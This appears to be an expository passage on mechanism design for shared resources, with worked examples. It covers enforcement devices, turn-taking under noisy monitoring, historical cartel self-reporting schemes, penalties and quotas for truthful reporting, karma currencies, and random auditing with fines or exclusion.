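The device makes lower payoffs possible, so the group can deter less patient users. In the running example, a device that permanently held everyone's payoff at 0 would reduce the δ needed to deter overuse from 0.5 to 4/14, or about 0.29. In simulations with server capacity capped at 10, Xiao and colleagues found that schemes without the device could no longer guarantee each user a minimum payoff once there were 15 users.

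These calculations assume that everybody sees every action, so the device never acts by mistake. With noisy monitoring, it harms innocent users as much as a breakdown does. Another version of the device identifies who sent each packet and drops only the offender's, which does not harm innocent users when the identification is right.

Either version requires the designer to commit to the punishment in advance, because flooding the server after a deviation brings the designer no benefit. *Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users* (2011) describes the same problem for radio transmitters. A designer free to decide afterwards would leave the device off, and users who predicted this would all transmit at full power. A rule that runs automatically and that the designer cannot easily override solves this problem, but it also punishes users when there is a false alarm.

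### Taking turns when the signal is coarse

Noisy signals need not destroy value, even when only two signals are possible and neither identifies the cheater. van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, study resources for which simultaneous use is so destructive that participants do best by taking turns. In each round, one participant uses the resource and the rest stay idle. Everyone then sees either a good signal or a bad one, and any profitable cheating by an idle participant makes the bad signal more likely.

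The active participant already has its favourite outcome, so the idle ones are the more likely cheaters. After a bad signal, the scheme gives the idle participants fewer future turns and the active one more, without needing to identify which idle participant cheated. The identification condition doesn't prevent this, because it rules out such transfers only when everybody is equally suspect.

In one of their examples, two participants each choose light or heavy use. If both choose light use, each gets a moderate payoff, and if both choose heavy use, each gets a low payoff b. If only one chooses heavy use, that participant gets B and the other gets nothing. Suppose B is 10, b is 1, and the moderate payoff is 4, so that taking turns at heavy use yields a total of 10 a round and mutual restraint only 8. Suppose also that the good signal appears 90% of the time when only one participant uses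 the resource heavily and 30% of the time when both do. By their formulas, any division of the 10 that gives each participant at least 1.5 can then last if δ is at least 0.60.

At δ = 0.7, suppose each has been promised an average of 5 a round, and the first participant is active. The promises for the future change like this:

| Signal | Active participant's new average | Idle participant's new average |
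|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.79 | 7.21 |
| Bad | 3.50 | 6.50 |

The idle participant would gain 1 now by cheating, which is worth 0.3 on the per-round scale. Cheating makes the bad signal 60 percentage points more likely, and a bad signal lowers the participant's future average by 0.71. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.71, also 0.3, so cheating brings no net gain. The promises add up to 10 after either signal, so a false alarm redistributes turns without wasting any.

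If the signal is worse, participants must be more patient and fewer divisions are possible. If the signal is good in 60% of rounds under single use and 40% under double use, each participant must get at least 3 of the 10, and δ must be at least 0.78. If those rates are 60% and 50%, each would need at least 6, which is impossible at any δ.

The rule also gives the active participant a reason to want a bad signal. The scheme works only if that participant would lose more by deliberately causing one than it would gain from the extra turns. Van der Schaar and colleagues impose this as a separate condition.

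*Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) applies the same idea to radio users who receive a distress signal when measured interference is too high. Each user can calculate whose turn is most urgent from the past signals alone. In the paper's simulations, taking turns beat schemes in which everyone responds to a distress signal by transmitting at full power for a while, even when those schemes used the best punishment length. Turn-taking fails when users barely interfere with one another, because an idle user then gains a lot by transmitting out of turn, but those users can transmit at the same time instead.

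### How many punishers are enough

A designer who cannot build a special device may still control some of the participants. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, considered a population in which agents meet in random pairs and the designer programs only some of the agents. The programmed agents punish any agent that has broken the rules, and the other agents just conform.

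Let e be the payoff from conforming, b the payoff from cheating a conforming agent, and v the most an offender can get from a punisher. If a fraction f of the agents are punishers, cheating does not pay in the long run when (1 − f)b + fv ≤ e. Rearranged, this says that

punishers / conforming agents ≥ (b − e)/(e − v).

The minimum ratio of punishers to conforming agents is the gain from cheating divided by the loss from meeting a punisher. With payoffs of 10 for conforming and 14 for cheating, there must be at least one punisher for every two conforming agents if punishers can hold an offender to 2. If they can push the offender down to −30, one for every ten is enough. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that last requirement rises to about one for every nine, because an offender gets one unpunished round before the punishers know about the cheating.

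The calculation assumes that punishers recognise offenders when they meet them. A few strong punishers can then replace many weak ones, but a false accusation by a strong punisher does more damage. Because the designer programs the punishers, they need no incentive to punish, unlike ordinary participants.

### Rewards for compliance

An enforcer could pay a participant 7.3 after each round without an alarm instead of fining it 7.3 after each alarm. An honest participant then expects 10 + 0.95 × 7.3, and a cheat expects 14 + 0.4 × 7.3. The difference between these payoffs is the same as under the fine, so the incentive to comply is also the same. This is because the reward is equivalent to paying the participant 7.3 every round and fining it 7.3 after each alarm.

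A reward and a fine of the same size are equivalent when the fixed payment that separates them changes nothing else. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect that payment from participants first. If every participant deposits 7.3 at the start of a round and gets it back unless the alarm sounds, the refund is presented as a reward, but losing it has the same effect as a fine of 7.3.

Without a deposit, somebody has to fund the rewards. In the running example, rewards would cost about 35 a round, more than two-thirds of the 50 that the resource yields, while fines would bring in 1.8. Rewards can also attract newcomers. If a fishery pays boats for staying within their quotas, more boats will want quotas. Fines deter newcomers and may drive away honest participants who expect false alarms.

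Rewards are worth including where participants are poor or free to leave, or where the designer needs to persuade only a few of them. The schemes above already include some rewards. Under penalty cards, participants who make modest claims improve their chance of clearing their record, and firms below quota receive what firms above quota pay.

### When the offender cannot pay

Raising a fine beyond what an offender can pay does not make it a stronger deterrent. If a participant has only 5, overuse raises the expected fine by at most 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, which is less than the 4 gained from overuse. An official fine of 100 would make no difference. For a fine of 5 to be enough, the detection rate would have to exceed the false-alarm rate by 80 percentage points instead of 55.

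An offender without money may still have future access to the resource, which can be suspended. A one-round suspension lowers a participant's payoff by about 8.6 at δ = 0.9 and requires no cash. Xiao and colleagues point out that intervention has a related advantage over prices and auctions, because it acts on the resource itself and users cannot avoid it.

A participant also won't voluntarily pay more than it would lose by leaving. If refusing to pay would cause a permanent breakdown of cooperation, it will pay up to 36 at δ = 0.9 but only 6 at δ = 0.6, less than the required 7.3. If the group can exclude a participant who refuses, the limit at δ = 0.6 rises to 15.

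Unpaid penalties can add up to more than a participant is willing to pay. A participant who will pay at most 36 and already owes 33 would refuse to pay if another 7.3 were added, so the debt would no longer work as a deterrent. Olszewski and Safronov describe their cards as a debt that the holder owes the other participants jointly and repays by being suspended. The limit on cards forces repayment before the debt grows too large to be worth honouring.

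None of these penalties deters a participant who intends to leave after the current round and has nothing the enforcer can seize later. Only a deposit collected beforehand or a block on excessive use will stop such a participant from overusing the resource. A designer who admits newcomers without knowing how patient they are should ask for the deposit at entry and can return it as they build a record they would not want to lose.

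## Getting participants to report truthfully

Payments from participants above quota to those below it work only if the usage figures are accurate. Suppose the enforcer in the running example charges slightly more than 0.4 for each unit above the quota of 20 and pays the same rate for each unit below it, but relies on participants' own reports instead of meters. Someone who takes 30 units and reports 20 pays nothing and keeps the whole gain of 4. Someone who takes 20 and reports 15 collects about 2 without using any less than the quota.

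The designer has to deter both overuse and lying, but these aims conflict because raising the charge for each reported unit increases what a participant saves by hiding one.

### Cartels that ran on their members' own figures

Several cartels depended on such reports. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the best documented ones, drawing mostly on European Commission decisions.

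The five main lysine producers divided up world sales for 1992, with quotas of 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto, 48,000 for Archer Daniels Midland, 37,000 for Kyowa, 20,500 for Sewon and 6,000 for Cheil. Every month, each firm reported its sales by phone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less, an arrangement called a guaranteed buy-in. Some members lied to avoid it. Cheil told the Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, nearly 5% of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

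The citric acid cartel ran from 1991 to 1995 and set quotas as market shares, from 32% for Haarmann and Reimer down to 5% for Cerestar. Four members reported their monthly sales to an executive of the fifth, Hoffmann-La Roche, who added his own firm's figure and phoned the results to everyone. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports. A firm that exceeded its quota one year had to buy from the others the next year, and at a meeting in November 1991 the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. The cartel's production stayed very close to its plan.

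The method is much older than these cases. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country whose steelmakers exceeded their quota paid 4 dollars into a common fund for each ton over, and a country below its quota received 2 dollars from the fund for each ton under. A country 1,000 tons over its quota that falsely reported being 500 tons under, and was not caught, would have saved 4,000 dollars and collected another 1,000. The agreement had no provision for a country that refused to pay.

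Despite these temptations, the lysine cartel largely succeeded, and the Commission found that the sales figures exchanged in the carbonless paper cartel were accurate. Auditing explains only part of this, because most cartels did not use auditors and firms could hide sales from them.

### Making low totals costly

Harrington and Skrzypacz's explanation is that firms hesitated to under-report because a low total put the whole agreement at risk. In their model, total demand varies at random between a known minimum and a known maximum and does not depend on the firms' prices. Each firm sees only its own price and sales. The scheme has five steps:

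1. Every firm charges the agreed price.
2. All firms report their sales at the same time.
3. Each firm pays a fee z for every unit it reports, and the other firms divide the money equally.
4. A public lottery decides whether the agreement continues. If the reports add up to the maximum possible demand, it continues for certain. Each unit below the maximum adds the same amount to the chance of collapse.
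5. If a firm fails to report or to pay, the agreement collapses for certain.

After a collapse, the firms compete as they would in a single round. They can do so permanently or for a limited time.

A firm that hides one unit saves z but lowers the total by one unit, which makes collapse more likely. If each missing unit raises the chance of collapse enough, the expected loss exceeds the saving.

A steep lottery tempts firms to do the opposite and report sales that never happened, to protect the agreement. The scheme therefore also makes the agreement likely to collapse if total reported sales exceed the maximum possible demand. A firm can't rule out that demand has already reached that maximum, so each sale it invents might push the total over. The cartel could also ask for invoices, which can expose invented sales. Under-reporting is the harder problem because no document can prove that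 a firm made no further sales.

The scheme is not always worth its cost. Let there be n firms, with mean demand μ and maximum demand M. If customers respond only to differences in price, the fee raises the price by z × n/(n − 1), as it did when sales were public. Each firm sells μ/n units on average and the fees cancel out, so the agreement brings each firm

zμ/(n − 1) a round.

Nobody knows who is responsible for a missing unit, or whether anyone is. So each missing unit has to cost every firm at least z in expected future profit. Even when all reports are honest, the total falls short of the maximum by M − μ on average, which costs each firm at least

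z(M − μ) a round.

The agreement is worth having only if the gain exceeds the cost, which means that

μ/(M − μ) > n − 1.

Raising the fee does not help, because it increases the value of collusion and the temptation to lie in the same proportion. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that if the condition holds and firms are patient enough, the scheme is an equilibrium.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 100. The mean is 75 and the average shortfall from the maximum is 25, so the ratio is 3. Three firms need a ratio above 2, so they pass. Four firms need a ratio above 3, so they just fail, and five firms fail because they need a ratio above 4. Five firms would pass if minimum demand were above 60. The lysine and citric acid cartels both had five members, so on this account their demand must have been fairly steady. Harrington and Skrzypacz find that plausible, because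 only unexpected swings matter and firms can foresee most of the effects of growth and the business cycle.

Even when the condition holds, the threat of collapse that keeps reports honest is expensive. With three firms and a fee of 1, it costs each firm at least 25 of the 37.5 a round that the agreement adds to its profit. At δ = 0.99, each missing unit must add about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of collapse. That chance is then about 2% in an average round, so an agreement lasts about 50 rounds even if its members never lie. As with the single alarm on total use, greater patience does not reduce the loss.

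The whole loss comes from uncertainty about the total. If everyone knew that demand was 75, reports adding up to 74 would prove that somebody had lied. The group could then threaten to stop cooperating after any mismatch, and honest members would never trigger the threat. This is a strong reason to meter the total even where individual meters are too expensive. Knowing the minimum can also help. If demand is never below 50 but often exactly 50, two firms can each have a quota of 25, and a firm that reports less receives a payment from the other in proportion to its shortfall. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that the firms then need to punish only totals below 50, which honest reports never produce.

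A designer who uses the lottery must know the mean and maximum of total use. If the estimate of the maximum is too high, honest totals look underreported, which causes needless breakdowns. If it is too low, honest reports sometimes exceed it. Lying lowers the average reported total. With demand between 50 and 100, the average of honest totals over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an average of 70 instead of 75 would be very unlikely by chance. However, it could also mean that demand had fallen, and it would not show who had lied.

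### Comparing reports that nobody can check

Reports can also help a group notice cheating. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, study firms that can cut prices secretly and see only their own sales. They show that, in some circumstances, collusion is difficult if the firms exchange no information, but publishing their total sales can make nearly perfect collusion possible. In a 2016 article, they reached a similar result for firms that tell one another their sales but cannot check the claims.

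The earlier result depends on firms' sales rising and falling together. Suppose that when two firms charge the same price, each has high sales half the time and low sales half the time, and their sales match in 90% of rounds. If one secretly cuts its price, its rival's sales are low 60% of the time whatever it sells itself, so it can no longer use its own sales to predict its rival's.

Both firms report "high" or "low" at the same time, and a price war follows if the reports differ. A firm that has not cut its price does best to report truthfully, since a truthful report matches the other firm's 90% of the time and a false one 10%. A firm that has cut its price can do no better than report "low", which matches 60% of the time. Comparing the reports therefore detects a price cut 40% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, even though nobody verifies the reports.

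Without the reports, the rival can detect cheating only from its own sales, which are low in 50% of rounds when nobody cheats and 60% when the other firm does. If cheating gains as much in a round as cooperation is worth, as in the running example, no price war based on sales alone can deter it. A price war based on mismatched reports can deter it if δ is at least about 0.83.

The method needs observations that are closely related when everyone complies and less so when someone cheats. Boats fishing the same grounds might qualify, since a good week for one is usually good for all. The designer has to know how often honest reports match. If the designer assumes 90% and the true rate is 75%, price wars will break out two and a half times as often as planned, and the designer won't be able to tell from the record alone whether the cause is cheating or a bad estimate.

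### Penalising reports that change

Sometimes a meter records only part of a participant's use. For example, the electricity company sees what a household with solar panels draws from the grid, which is the household's use minus what its panels produce. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, propose a penalty for this case. It assumes that the participant's true use, D, stays the same from round to round.

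In the simplest version, the meter shows all of D with probability p in each round and zero otherwise. The participant may report any amount that is at least the reading. It pays 1 for each unit it reports and, from the second round on, a penalty of r times the change from its previous report. An honest participant always reports D, so it never pays the penalty.

The most tempting lie, when r is close to the level needed for honesty, is to report zero until the meter reveals D and tell the truth from then on. Over T rounds, this saves D in every round before the first full reading, an expected total of

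D × (1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^T]/p.

The liar pays the penalty rD once, if the first full reading comes after the first round. (A full reading in the first round contradicts no earlier report.) The expected penalty is

rD × (1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^(T−1)].

Truth-telling is best when the penalty is at least as large as the saving, which gives the threshold in Wu and colleagues' theorem:

r ≥ [1 − (1 − p)^T] / [p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)].

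With p = 0.3, r must be at least 5.67 in a game of two rounds, 3.38 in a game of ten and about 3.33 (1/p) in a long one. A longer game needs a smaller penalty because the meter has more chances to detect the lie.

The designer has to know p. If it sets r at 3.33 but the meter reveals D only 20% of the time, everybody lies, because in a long game lying until exposed saves 4D on average and incurs 2.67D in penalties. A liar's report is recognizable because it stays at zero, jumps to D in the round of the first full reading and never falls again. At penalty rates below 1, reports instead follow the meter up and down.

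*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) analyses payment schemes for a designer who has only an estimate of how observations are distributed. Adding a safety margin to the conditions for honesty keeps truth-telling the best strategy when the estimate is somewhat wrong, but a larger margin makes the scheme more expensive, and the protection it can give is limited. Setting r at 5 would cover any p down to 0.2 in a long game, but it would also charge an honest participant 10 instead of 6.7 if its use really changed by 2 units.

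If the meter shows a varying fraction of use, no finite penalty produces complete honesty. When the reading is equally likely to be anything between zero and actual use, it is at least 90% of actual use in one round out of ten, and a penalty rate of about 10 gets participants to report at least 90% of their use. Wu and colleagues also consider participants who divide a fixed cost in proportion to their reports. With five participants and p = 0.3, the penalty needed to make honesty the best choice whatever the others do is about 2.5 times the penalty needed when the others are honest.

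### Limiting claims of urgency

Participants' needs often change from round to round, and a penalty for changing reports then punishes honest participants. Suppose a scheduler gives priority to participants who say their work is urgent. Priority is worth 10 to a participant in an urgent round and 1 in an ordinary one, and nobody else can tell whether a round is urgent. If a participant's work is urgent in 30% of rounds, at random, its honest report changes about 42 times in 100 rounds. The participant would be penalized for each change, while one that always claimed urgency would never be penalized.

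A simple alternative is to let each participant claim urgency in only 30 of every 100 rounds. A participant who claims urgency in an ordinary round then gains 1 but may lose 10 by having no claim left for an urgent round. University grading curves similarly limit teachers who would like to give everybody an A.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version that uses no payments. Participants report their preferences on many similar decisions, and each must report every possible preference as often as it is known to occur. The designer then makes every decision as if the reports were true. If the target rule is efficient, meaning no other rule would make somebody better off on average without making somebody else worse off, there is an equilibrium in which participants lie only where this quota forces them to. The share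 of forced lies shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows.

The proof considers a participant who swaps two reports, calling an urgent round ordinary and an ordinary round urgent. The others are no worse off on average, because they face the same mix of claims as before. So if the swap also helped the participant, the target rule would not be efficient.

Chance makes some lies unavoidable under a quota. A participant who expects 30 urgent rounds out of 100, and so gets 30 claims, may have 22 or 38. With 38, it goes without priority in 8 urgent rounds. With 22, it spends the 8 spare claims on ordinary rounds. On average, the quota produces the wrong decision in about 3.6% of rounds. The error rate would be about 8% over periods of 20 rounds and about 1.2% over 1,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show the general pattern, that the share of errors falls with the square root of the number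 of decisions. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives a closely related example of an employee who wants computing power or an intern's help for some of many projects.

With more than two kinds of report, a participant may lie more often than the quota forces it to. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original article, which overlooked this. Suppose a participant must request A, B and C once each over three rounds, and its true needs are A, A and B, in that order. It can meet the quota with one lie by requesting A, C, B. But if getting C when it needs A would be disastrous, it may prefer to request A, B, C, which takes two lies. With k kinds of report, the number of lies can reach k − 1 times the number the quota forces. The fraction of reports that are lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

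Patience matters when the rounds come one after another. A participant with δ = 0.99 saves its claims for urgent rounds until near the end of the period. With δ = 0.9, the last of 30 claims is worth almost nothing if saved for an urgent round far in the future. This participant does best to claim urgency in each of the first 23 rounds, whatever its needs, and save only the last seven claims for urgent rounds. It runs out of claims around round 46 on average. Impatient participants therefore need shorter periods, even though shorter periods produce more forced errors.

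The designer must also know how often participants are really urgent. The table shows what happens to a patient participant when the quota of 30 is wrong.

| Truly urgent rounds in 100 | Urgent rounds without priority | False claims | How the record looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | Claims in all of the last 12 or so rounds |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Claims spread over the whole period |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | Claims run out around round 75 |

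The number of claims is 30 in every row, so the mistake shows only in their timing. A quota that is 10 points too low leaves a tenth of all rounds without the priority they need, however long the scheme runs. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, unless the target rule is trivial, no way of linking decisions can approach the right outcomes for every frequency in a range, though quotas offer the best available guarantee against a wrong estimate.

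If a designer corrects quotas by raising them for anyone who runs out early, participants who expect this will run out early on purpose. The designer can avoid this by estimating the frequency from other participants' records or from audits of a sample of claims.

Quotas have an advantage when participants know little about one another, because each knows that the others' claims must fit their quotas, whatever it believes about their needs. A group could still coordinate its claims against another participant. With three or more participants, Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme checks whether any group's claims vary with another participant's claims more than chance would explain. If they do, it replaces the group's claims with random ones.

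Participants may also want to leave after an unusually bad run of results. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting participants withdraw after they see the results, but only from all the decisions at once. If they could withdraw from single decisions, they could lie freely and then cancel the outcomes they disliked.

### Paying with an artificial currency

A quota fixes both the number of claims and the strength of each. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, study a more flexible budget. Each participant holds points, called karma, that it cannot buy with money. Whenever two participants want the same resource, such as the next available taxi, the scheme works as follows:

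1. Each secretly bids some of its points, up to its balance.
2. The higher bidder gets the resource, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. The winner pays its bid, either to the loser or into a pool that the system shares out among everyone.

A participant who yields in one round is in a stronger position later. Claiming urgency in an ordinary round uses up points that would have helped in an urgent one, so the designer never needs to know whether a claim was true.

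Elokda and colleagues computed the equilibrium for a large population in which losing a contest reduced a participant's payoff by 10 when the need was urgent and by 1 otherwise. Urgent needs were rare, and participants could often predict them. Participants bid more points when their need was urgent and saved points when they expected urgency soon. If they cared enough about the future, the resource went to the more urgent participant almost as often as it would have under a planner who knew everyone's needs. The points also spread access among participants much more evenly than that planner did.

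Impatience weakens the scheme, as it does a quota. Participants bid everything they have if they care only about the present. If the points that winners give up go directly to the losers, nearly all the points end up with one participant at a time, and the allocation is no better than a coin toss. Sharing those points among everyone performed better at low levels of patience, because fewer participants were short of points when something urgent came up. At the other extreme, participants who did not discount the future at all bid a single point when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise, however large their balance, and many had no points left when they needed one.

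The designer does not need to know how often each participant is urgent, but it must still decide how to treat those who are urgent more often. In one calculation, 10% of the population was urgent half the time and everyone else a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent participants won 43.6% of their contests and the rest won 50.7%. A planner who saw every need would have let the frequently urgent group win 68%. So a participant gains nothing by pretending to be urgent more often, but one whose needs really are greater gets no extra help. In the scheduling example, a participant with 40 urgent rounds could spread its points more thinly instead of running out at round 75, though it would win fewer of those contests. The designer can give that participant extra points if it thinks the participant deserves more.

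It also has to choose how many points to issue and how to share them out. The bids don't show who has lied about an urgent need, and Elokda and colleagues argue that in a large, anonymous population it is not obvious how anyone could detect this. Balances are more informative. If many participants have no points when they most need them, while others hold large reserves, the currency no longer reflects need. When half the participants were much more patient than the rest, they built up larger balances and won somewhat more often. A small tax on points, rising with the balance and shared out equally, evened this out.

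These results assume that participants already bid optimally, and how people would learn to do so is an open question. Food banks in the United States use a similar scheme, in which they receive "shares" to bid for donated food. Elokda and colleagues report that the food banks take part actively and that donations move more freely than before.

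## Auditing when checks are costly

An artificial currency makes exaggeration expensive but does not reveal who exaggerated. An audit is a costly check that shows what one participant really used or needed. For example, an inspector might weigh a boat's catch. The designer has to decide how often to audit, whom to audit and what should happen to anyone caught.

### Why checks should be random

Suppose an audit costs the enforcer 2, and a participant caught overusing pays the enforcer a fine of 20. If the enforcer audited every round, nobody would overuse, and it would spend 2 a round without collecting any fines. If it never audited, everyone would overuse, and an audit would then bring in 18 after its cost. A fixed schedule also fails, because participants overuse in the rounds they know won't be audited.

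Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The enforcer audits each participant in 20% of rounds, which makes the expected fine equal to the gain of 4 from overuse. Each participant overuses in 10% of rounds, which makes the expected fine income equal to the cost of the audit. Doubling the fine halves both rates. But if the enforcer received a fixed bonus of 20 for each offender caught instead of the fine, a larger fine would reduce audits and leave overuse at 10%.

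An enforcer does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Committing to audit slightly more than 20% of rounds stops overuse, although the enforcer audits barely more often than it would without commitment. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) assumes such commitment, as does most work on audit design. This assumption is demanding because an enforcer whose audits keep finding nothing has a reason to stop paying for them.

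Participants may doubt that audits are taking place. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) analyses firms that are unsure whether an inspector has the capacity to inspect often. Each round without an audit makes limited capacity seem more likely, and beyond a certain point every firm that weighs costs and benefits breaks the rules. Suppose participants think there is a 10% chance that the enforcer audits only 1% of rounds, and otherwise believe it audits 10%. Each round without an audit multiplies the odds of the low rate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After 24 rounds without an audit, participants think the low rate is more likely than not, yet an enforcer auditing at the 10% rate has an 8% chance of conducting no audits in 24 rounds. One audit divides the odds of the low rate by 10, even if it finds nothing. The enforcer should therefore publish how many audits it carries out, including those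 that find no violations.

### Fewer checks and larger fines

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that depends on the chance and size of punishment. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves it between parties, so an enforcer can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. In the running example, the audit rate times the fine must be at least 4 to deter cheating. The table assumes that an audit costs 2 and wrongly convicts an honest participant 1% of the time.

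| Audit rate | Smallest fine | Cost of auditing all five, per round | An honest participant pays a fine about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 200 rounds |
| 10% | 40 | 1 | 1,000 rounds |
| 1% | 404 | 0.1 | 10,000 rounds |

The rarest audits cost the least, but they rely on the largest fines, which sometimes fall on honest participants by mistake. An honest participant loses an average of 0.04 a round in every row, but larger fines concentrate that loss on fewer participants. In the last row, an unlucky participant loses more than 40 rounds of income for something it did not do, which few groups would accept.

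Offenders' limited means and legal limits on fines also restrict penalties, so to deter cheating, the audit rate must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the most an offender can lose. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples of real fines. China's export control authority charges five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. To deter a trader who keeps the whole turnover, the chance of being caught must be at least 20% at the lowest fine and 10% at the highest. A driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll and up to 100 dollars more, so deterring evasion of a 5-dollar toll requires at least a 4.8% chance of catching the driver.

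Concealment is the most damaging problem because large fines encourage it. Suppose an offender who learns that an audit has begun can spend 20 to destroy the evidence. With a fine of 8, no offender would do so. With a fine of 404 and an audit rate of 1%, every offender would, and the expected loss from overusing would fall from 4 to 0.2. Raising the fine above 20 adds no deterrence here, so the enforcer has to audit at least 20% of rounds. Making evidence harder to destroy, for instance by copying logs to a machine that participants cannot reach, can therefore save more audits than raising the fine.

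### Dividing audits among different claims

Some false claims pay more than others. The US Supplemental Security Income programme pays monthly benefits only to applicants who meet certain conditions, including reporting less than $2,000 in countable assets, and the agency cannot check everyone. Das and colleagues work out how to divide audits among types of claim in such cases, assuming that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

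A false claim is worth the payment minus the audit rate times the penalty. The agency can pick a value u and bring every worthwhile lie down to it by setting

audit rate = (payment − u)/penalty.

Suppose claims pay 2, 5 or 10 and the penalty for a false claim is twice the payment. If the agency sets u, the expected payoff from falsely claiming 5 or 10, at 2, it audits 30% of claims for 5 and 40% of claims for 10. It never needs to audit claims for 2, because nobody gains by claiming the smallest payment. At slightly higher rates, everyone tells the truth. If audits are expensive, the agency may prefer to set u at 4, which lowers the audit rates to 10% and 30%. Applicants entitled to 2 then lie, while those entitled to 5 or 10 stay honest.

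Das and colleagues show that the best policy is always close to one of a short list of such thresholds, which an algorithm can search quickly. They find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see how many claims of each kind arrive before setting its rates. This assumes, among other things, that no single claimant can shift the overall distribution of claims. Their model implies that larger penalties never hurt, but it leaves out mistaken convictions and concealment.

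### Exclusion as the fine

A participant's largest possible loss is often its future access to the resource. In the running example at δ = 0.9, a participant excluded for good loses 10 in every later round, worth 90 today. Auditing 4/90, or 4.4%, of rounds is therefore enough to deter cheating that gains 4.

| δ | Loss from permanent exclusion | Smallest audit rate | Audits per round for five participants |
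|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 40% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 17% | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.4% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 0.4% | 0.02 |

Permanent exclusion was much too harsh a response to the noisy alarm, because honest participants lasted only 20 rounds on average. It is far safer when an audit must confirm the cheating first. Honest participants are audited about every 23 rounds, so if 1% of those audits wrongly find cheating, they keep access for about 2,250 rounds on average.

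A deposit can also serve as the fine, but taking it in instalments makes it a weaker deterrent. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study services that run language models for customers. Each provider pledges cryptocurrency as a deposit. Providers can cheat by answering with a cheaper model than promised, so a verifier reruns a random sample of queries. A provider caught cheating loses a fixed share of its remaining deposit.

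Suppose the gain from cheating is 4, the audit rate 10%, the share 20% and the deposit 200. The expected loss in the first round is 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4, so cheating appears not to pay. But each time the enforcer catches the cheat, the deposit shrinks and later fines shrink with it, while the gain from cheating stays at 4. Shang and colleagues show that the expected loss in the first round must exceed the gain by a factor of at least

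1 + δ × audit rate × share/(1 − δ).

The deposit has to be 236 at δ = 0.9 and 596 at δ = 0.99. Patient providers are harder to deter here, the reverse of the usual pattern, because they care more about the later rounds, when little of the deposit is left. Confiscating the whole deposit and ending the relationship at the first offence removes the problem.

Shang and colleagues calculate that three existing services pass the one-round test, yet a provider could still raise its income by 1.5% to 8.2% by cheating at δ = 0.95. These figures depend on their estimates of what a cheaper model saves. They assume δ is between 0.92 and 0.98 per day, but the daily exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5%, imply a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, which would make the problem worse. They propose auditing more often after suspicious results, increasing fines for providers with bad records and releasing deposits slowly.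 Auditing more often after suspicious results cuts the baseline audit rate needed by a factor of 2.6 at δ = 0.95. In simulations, all three measures together reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

### Checking claims of need

Exclusion can also keep participants honest about how much they need a resource. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner who gives one resource to one participant in each of T rounds. Each participant's value for the resource varies at random between 0 and 1, and only the participant knows it. The planner cannot charge money and does not know how often each participant has urgent needs, information it would need to set a claim quota. It can audit the winner only after the winner has used the resource, so a liar keeps what it gained.

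The simplest rule is for the planner to give the resource to whoever reports the highest value, audit the winner with a fixed probability p, and permanently exclude anyone caught making a false report. Dai and colleagues measure the rule's regret, the total value lost compared with always serving the participant who values the resource most. With n participants, regret is at most n(n − 1)/p, and the planner makes pT audits on average over T rounds. With five participants and p = 10%, regret is at most 200, but a 1,000-round game takes 100 audits on average.

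A fixed rate wastes audits early in the game, when participants have a lot to lose, and audits too rarely near the end. The better rule adjusts the rate to each winner. A lie gains at most 1, and exclusion costs a participant everything it expected to win later. The planner should therefore audit with probability

1/(rounds left × the participant's expected gain per round),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Das and colleagues found no benefit in adaptive audits because each claim in their model stands alone. Over many rounds, adapting the rate helps because the size of the threat changes.

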